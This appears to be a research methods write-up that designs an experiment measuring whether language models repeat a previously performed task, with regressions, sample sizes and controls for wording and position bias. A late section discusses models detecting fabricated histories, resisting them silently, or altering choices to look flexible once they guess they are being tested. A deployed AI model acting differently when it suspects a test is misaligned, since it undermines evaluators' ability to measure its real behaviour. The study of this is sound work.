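Let task A be summarising a short news article and task B be writing three quiz questions about one. A coin toss decides which task the user requests, and the model does that task for three articles in a row. The user then supplies a fourth article and lets the model pick either task. The model names its choice on the first line and then does the task, as in the trials that Wang and colleagues used to measure standing preferences. Carryover is

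$$C = P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{did A}) - P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{did B}).$$

If the model chooses summaries 70% of the time after summaries and 40% of the time after quiz questions, then $C = 0.70 - 0.40 = 0.30$. A stronger standing preference for summaries might raise these rates to 80% and 50%, but $C$ would still be 0.30. A model that chose summaries 90% of the time after either task would have a carryover of zero, even though it would usually follow one summary with another.

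The coin toss also makes the repeat rate a measure of $C$. Half the trials begin with each task, so the model in the first example repeats its task in $(0.70 + 0.60)/2 = 65\%$ of trials, which is $0.5 + C/2$. This formula holds for any standing preference, but not for the alchemy game, where the players had chosen most of their earlier potions themselves.

Trials without an earlier task show how much each task contributes to the carryover. If the model chooses summaries 55% of the time in these trials, both tasks contribute equally. If it chooses them 70% of the time, only the quiz questions contribute. A negative $C$ would mean that the model tends to switch tasks.

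A very strong preference can still hide carryover, because probabilities can't exceed 1. In the first example, the odds of choosing a summary are 3.5 times as high after summaries as after quiz questions. If a model chose summaries 90% of the time even after quiz questions, the same factor would raise this to only 97%, a carryover of 0.07. The experimenter should use pairs of tasks that the model chooses about equally often, and analyse the odds as well as the probabilities.

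### Four changes

| Feature | Standard version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and format | The options are "summarise" and "write quiz questions", laid out like the earlier requests | The options are "condense" and "test the reader", in a new layout |
| Author | A note says that the model wrote the replies above | A note says that another assistant wrote them |
| User's wishes | The user mentions the article's length | The user says that both tasks would be equally useful this time |
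| Continuity of the text | A notice says that the display settings have changed | A notice says that the old session has ended and a new one has begun |

The four features give 16 combinations, and each can follow either first task, for a total of 32 conditions. Every added sentence has a counterpart of about the same length, so length can't explain a difference in results. The old text stays in the input after the session break because deleting it would remove the evidence that all four explanations rely on.

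The experimenter should have the model actually do the first three tasks, save the transcripts, and reuse them in every condition. This keeps the earlier replies identical, as they were in Xiao and Yu's comparison of authorship labels but not in Huang and colleagues' filler test.

### What each explanation predicts

The entries in this table describe changes in carryover. The last three rows are additions to the basic design.

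| Change | Lexical recency | Local consistency | Inferred user intent | Discourse continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording and format | Large fall | No change | No change | Little change |
| Another assistant did the work | No change | Large fall | No change | Little change |
| Both tasks equally useful to the user | No change | No change | Fall to zero | Possible fall |
| New session, old text kept | No change | Little change | Possible fall | Large fall |
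| More unrelated text in between | Fall | Little change | Little change | Possible fall |
| More repetitions of the first task | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Base model instead of tuned model | Larger | Unclear | Probably smaller | Still present |

All the explanations predict a rise with repetitions, so finding one would support all of them. Wording and authorship separate the explanations best, because for each, only one explanation predicts a large fall. The user's wishes and the session break are less useful for separating inferred user intent from discourse continuation, because a fall in either row could fit both explanations.

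The local consistency column is for the stronger form of that explanation, since the weaker form predicts equal carryover from another assistant's work.

Random assignment may also understate local consistency because, as with the Putin essays, a task done on request reveals little about whoever did it. Another version could let the model choose its first task but randomly tell it that the user already has plenty of either summaries or quiz questions. The experimenter should then compare trials by which message the model received, not by which task it chose, because the choice would also reflect the model's standing preferences.

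### How one change can leak into another

In the basic design, the user stays the same and says that both tasks are equally useful. Saying that a new user is now typing would be the simplest way to change the user's wishes, but it would also begin a new conversation within the transcript, so inferred user intent and discourse continuation would both predict less carryover.

A follow-up experiment could have several colleagues take turns adding articles to one shared queue, so that a new user arrives without a break in the activity.

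Another option is to keep every earlier request but tell the model that a program drew them at random. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, made a similar change in a game where a model sends money to a partner who may return some. They trained a Qwen model on documents that described AI users as exploitative. After ten exchanges in which the partner returned little, the model sent \$0.08 when the partner was a person and \$7.19 when a random device with the same record controlled the returns. A model's response to identical figures can therefore depend heavily on who or what produced them.

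A session break can itself suggest that the user wants a different task, since people often open a new session for that reason. Testing the break both with and without a statement of the user's wishes helps separate the explanations. If the break reduces carryover only when the user hasn't mentioned any wishes, it probably works by changing what the model infers about the user. If it has the same effect after the user has called both tasks equally useful, inferred intent is a poor explanation.

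A change of assistant may suggest that the user was unhappy with the earlier work, so the note should give a mundane reason for the change, such as routine scheduling. If the instruction is reworded, the model may treat "condense" as a different task from "summarise". To test this, the experimenter can have the model follow each instruction on the same articles and check whether a judge can tell the results apart.

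### Lag, repetitions and base models

To vary lag, the experimenter could insert 0, 500 or 5,000 words of reference text between the earlier task and the choice. The text should contain no requests, because requests for other tasks would also be evidence that the user switches tasks, and all the explanations based on inference would then predict less carryover.

Some evidence suggests that unrelated text doesn't change standing preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini which of two outcomes they preferred, with and without long software engineering material before the question. The preferences stayed very similar. But the models only stated preferences between outcomes, such as saving a child and saving a model's weights, so the new experiment would need its own check with tasks.

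The task could be repeated one, three or six times. Every explanation predicts more carryover with more repetitions, so the explanations can be separated only by how repetition interacts with the other changes. If six summaries produce more carryover than one only when the options reuse the old wording, the extra repetitions have mainly strengthened the effect of the wording.

Base models need a slightly different procedure. The experimenter can write the session as a plain transcript, end it where the assistant is about to name a task, and compare the probabilities the model gives the two tasks' names. Tuned models should be given both the transcript and the chat version, so that a difference in format isn't mistaken for an effect of training.

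### The regression and its interactions

The analysis can use a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of a choice. Let $h$ be $+\tfrac12$ after task A and $-\tfrac12$ after task B. Let $W$ (wording), $S$ (source of the earlier work), $U$ (user's wishes) and $T$ (text) be 0 in the standard version and 1 in the changed one. Let $o$ be $+\tfrac12$ if A is listed first and $-\tfrac12$ if B is. Then

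$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{logit} P(\text{A}) ={}& \alpha + \gamma h + h(\beta_W W + \beta_S S + \beta_U U + \beta_T T)\\ &+ \delta_W W + \delta_S S + \delta_U U + \delta_T T + \lambda o.\end{aligned}$$

$\alpha$ is the standing preference, and $\gamma$ is the carryover in the standard version. With choice rates of 0.70 and 0.40, $\gamma = \log 3.5 \approx 1.25$. The experiment is about the $\beta$ terms, which are interactions with the history. The $\delta$ terms cover effects of the changes that are unrelated to history, such as a preference for the word "condense" over "summarise".

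If $\beta_W$ were $-0.75$, new wording would leave a log-odds carryover of 0.50. With the same standing preference, the probabilities would be about 0.62 and 0.49, so carryover would fall from 0.30 to 0.12. We could then attribute much of the carryover to words and format, but the rest would need another explanation.

Further interaction terms show whether the effects of two changes overlap. Suppose the user's statement alone lowers the log-odds carryover by 0.75 and the session break alone lowers it by 0.50. If they act separately, making both changes should lower it by 1.25. If making both lowers it by only 0.75, the term $hUT$ has a coefficient of $+0.50$, and the break adds nothing to the effect of the statement. That would suggest that the break had worked through inferred intent, and that the remaining carryover has some other cause.

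The experimenter should fit the regression separately for each model before averaging. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) used a similar regression to test whether moral verdicts depend on the language of a story. The average effect of the language was near zero, because some models became harsher and others more lenient. Carryover could cancel out in the same way if one model tends to repeat a task and another tends to switch to a different one.

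### How many trials it would take

Suppose that a model chooses summaries 70% of the time in one cell of the design and 60% in another. The number of independent trials per cell needed to detect this difference is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1 = 0.70$, $p_2 = 0.60$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.65. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The answer is about 356 trials per cell, or 712 in total.

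Detecting a change in carryover takes more trials, because carryover is itself a difference between two choice rates. If new wording moves those rates from 0.70 and 0.40 to 0.65 and 0.45, carryover falls by 10 points, from 0.30 to 0.20. Detecting this takes about 726 trials in each of four cells, or roughly 2,900 in total. Spread over the 32 conditions, this comes to about 91 trials per condition, and every trial contributes to the test of each feature.

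But those 91 trials may not be enough. If the user's statement removes carryover completely, new wording can reduce carryover only in the half of the trials without that statement. This halves the average effect of wording, so detecting it takes four times as many trials, about 11,600. Detecting a 10-point overlap between two changes takes about the same number. A sensible minimum is therefore around 12,000 trials per model, before allowing for trials that aren't independent.

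This experiment would be affordable to run on many models. Wang and colleagues collected more than 50,000 choices from 20 models for about \$800, although the histories here would make each trial longer and so more expensive.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can use simulation to estimate the sample size needed when items are correlated. It also corrects for multiple tests, which is important here because testing four features on several models creates many chances for a false positive.

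### Repeated samples and paraphrases

Ten replies to one prompt are worth less than single replies to ten prompts. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a standard correction, the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1),$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of replies per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With ten replies and a correlation of 0.5, this is 5.5, so the 356 trials per cell become about 1,960.

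In the proposed experiment, trials that reuse the same saved transcript or articles are related, so they should count as one cluster when calculating the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that, on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for related questions.

When a model answers without reasoning first, the experimenter can avoid sampling noise by reading the probabilities of the two task names directly. If the model reasons first, the experimenter can draw several replies to each prompt and average them. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are. Lowering it here could erase the effect. A model that chose summaries with a probability of 0.75 after summaries and 0.60 after quiz questions would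 always choose summaries after either task at a temperature of zero, so its measured carryover would be zero.

Using the same articles after both first tasks also helps, because any pull that an article exerts towards one option then mostly cancels out.

Wording is a larger risk than sampling noise. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how far an assertive claim by the user sways a model's answer, and found effects of 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points with three different prompt wordings. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B picked the suggested answer 70.8% of the time before paraphrasing and 4.2% after. If an experiment used only one wording per condition, researchers could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of authorship or intent.

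*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports smaller differences. When models stood in for people in psychology experiments, paraphrasing moved scores by at most 13.3 points, always less than the differences between the study's main designs. But even a 13-point shift would obscure the 10-point change in carryover that the sample size above is meant to detect.

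The remedy is to treat each paraphrase as a random draw from all the ways of writing the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) connects this to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers generalise from a few stimuli as if they were the only ones that mattered. In the regression, paraphrase $p$ adds the terms

$$a_p + b_p h,$$

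where $a_p$ is how much the paraphrase favours task A and $b_p$ is how much it alters carryover. Many analyses include only the first term, called a random intercept. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a random intercept does much the same job as clustered standard errors. It would not be enough here, since carryover itself may vary from one paraphrase to another. For the same reason, the effects of the four changes should be free to vary too.

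Three paraphrases are too few to estimate that variation. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model for small or clustered samples, where the usual confidence intervals tend to fail.

The experiment also tests wording, so the paraphrases should vary the sentences around the options without changing the match between old and new task names. The changed version needs several pairs of new names, for example using "shorten" as well as "condense".

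The same reasoning limits claims about language models in general. A panel of ten is a small sample of models, however many trials each one completes, so the results mainly describe those ten.

### The order of the options

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites work in which trivial changes, such as new option labels, altered models' answers more than 70% of the time. The experimenter has to randomise the order of the two tasks in every condition, because a model's position bias may differ between conditions. Wang and colleagues found that the bias can reverse between types of task. Mistral Large tended to pick the second option when choosing questions to answer, but strongly favoured the first when choosing office work.

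Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking the first or always the second option is often how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When they averaged over both orders, the models' choices fit a consistent set of preferences much better. This is a problem for the proposed experiment, which deliberately uses pairs of tasks between which the model is nearly indifferent.

Averaging over both orders doesn't fully correct for position bias. Suppose that a model with no standing preference picks the first option 95% of the time when it has no history. Suppose also that its odds of choosing summaries are 3.5 times as high after a history of summaries as after a history of quiz questions. The carryover would then be only about 0.06 in either order, compared with about 0.30 without the bias. The regression allows for the bias by estimating $\lambda$, but a bias this strong makes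 the estimate of carryover much less precise. A short pretest should exclude models or prompts that show it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that someone has tampered with its history. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with trivial preferences. In one version, a model that consistently preferred indie games to blockbusters saw an invented earlier reply in which it chose blockbusters, then had to give a final answer.

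In 28% of trials in this version, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the reply as foreign. Across all the models and types of tampering, identifying foreign text and resisting it were almost uncorrelated, so asking a model whether its history looks authentic doesn't show whether tampering has affected its choice. In the proposed experiment, resistance without identification would pull the model back towards its usual preference and make carryover look smaller than it is.

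Saved transcripts of real work avoid most of this problem, but the model may not believe the false note that another assistant wrote them if it recognises its own style. When asked, several models in the same study could distinguish their own earlier replies from replacements better than chance. The experimenter could add transcripts by a second model and present each set both as the model's own work and as another assistant's. Local consistency then predicts that carryover depends on who the model believes wrote the transcript. If carryover depends more on the true author than on the label, the model probably didn't believe the note.

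Formatting can also reveal the manipulation to the model. In one of Wang, Mahajan and colleagues' tests, the evaluation software inserted hidden tags into some earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence of who had written the messages, and removing the tags changed the results. An experimenter should therefore inspect the raw input that reaches the model. Some models can't be tested with invented histories. Xiao and Yu report that Fable 5's safety layer blocked their fabricated tool records.

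The model might also guess that the study is about repetition and switch tasks to look flexible. In a separate copy of the conversation, the experimenter can ask the model what it thinks the study is testing, who wrote the earlier replies and how likely the user is to prefer each task. The questions go in a copy so that they can't influence the model's choice of task.

Such answers are only a partial check. In Kumar and colleagues' money game, two versions of a model predicted similar returns from an AI user with a generous record, \$14.9 and \$15.2, yet one sent that user about \$3.7 and the other about \$8.6. A change in the model's stated predictions shows that it has registered the new information, but not that its choice depends on that information.

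### Named and performed choices

A model could name one task and then do the other, for example by writing "quiz questions" and then producing a fourth summary. That would be an intrusion following a free choice, so the experimenter should score the name and the work separately. If changing the wording affected only the name, lexical recency would explain the label the model wrote but not which task it did.

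Mazeika and colleagues asked only for a bare answer of "A" or "B", which would not reveal such a mismatch. To save money, the experimenter can stop a reply after a few hundred tokens, as long as the model isn't told in advance. Reading the probabilities of the two names costs even less, but it can't show what the model would have done, so it should only supplement the full trials.

### Results that would refute each explanation

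Finding no effect counts against an explanation only if the experiment could have detected one. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a fall would matter, for example a third of the standard carryover, and conclude that there is no meaningful effect only if the confidence interval excludes a fall that large.

If carryover stayed the same with new wording and a new format, lexical recency could not explain carryover in general. If carryover disappeared, the other three explanations would be harder to defend, provided the model had treated the reworded options as the same tasks.

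Crediting the work to another assistant would refute the strong form of local consistency if it made no difference even when the model treated the note as true. This result should also hold when the model had chosen its first task. A fall in how often the model repeated the task would be less decisive, because the model may give less weight to a stranger's work. The experimenter could check this by describing the other assistant as equally reliable.

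The inferred user intent explanation fails if the model reports that the user is indifferent and still favours its previous task as strongly as before. This outcome is quite possible, since *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which the order and labels of options still influenced models that had been told to ignore them. A copycat habit from training would also produce this outcome. But the habit might weaken when the work belongs to someone else, which would make it look like local consistency. Comparing models before and after training on long, steady runs would help separate these two explanations.

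Discourse continuation is the hardest explanation to refute. Almost any change to a transcript alters what kind of text it is, so a defender could explain most results afterwards. The session break is a fair test only if the experimenter first shows that the activity in a text tends to change after such a break, which a base model can roughly check. If the break sharply reduces carryover in the base model but leaves it intact in the tuned version, discourse continuation is a poor explanation of the tuned model's behaviour.

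Some results would be ambiguous. If all four changes reduce the carryover only partly, several causes could be contributing, or any unusual sentence before the choice could be distracting the model from its history. The matched sentences in the standard version make distraction less likely but don't rule it out. If the user's statement and the session break each remove all the carryover, both inferred user intent and discourse continuation remain possible.

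The standard version might also produce no carryover. That would show that three summaries didn't make this model more likely to choose a fourth, but it would provide little evidence about intrusion or stale actions, where the model returns to the old task despite a new request.
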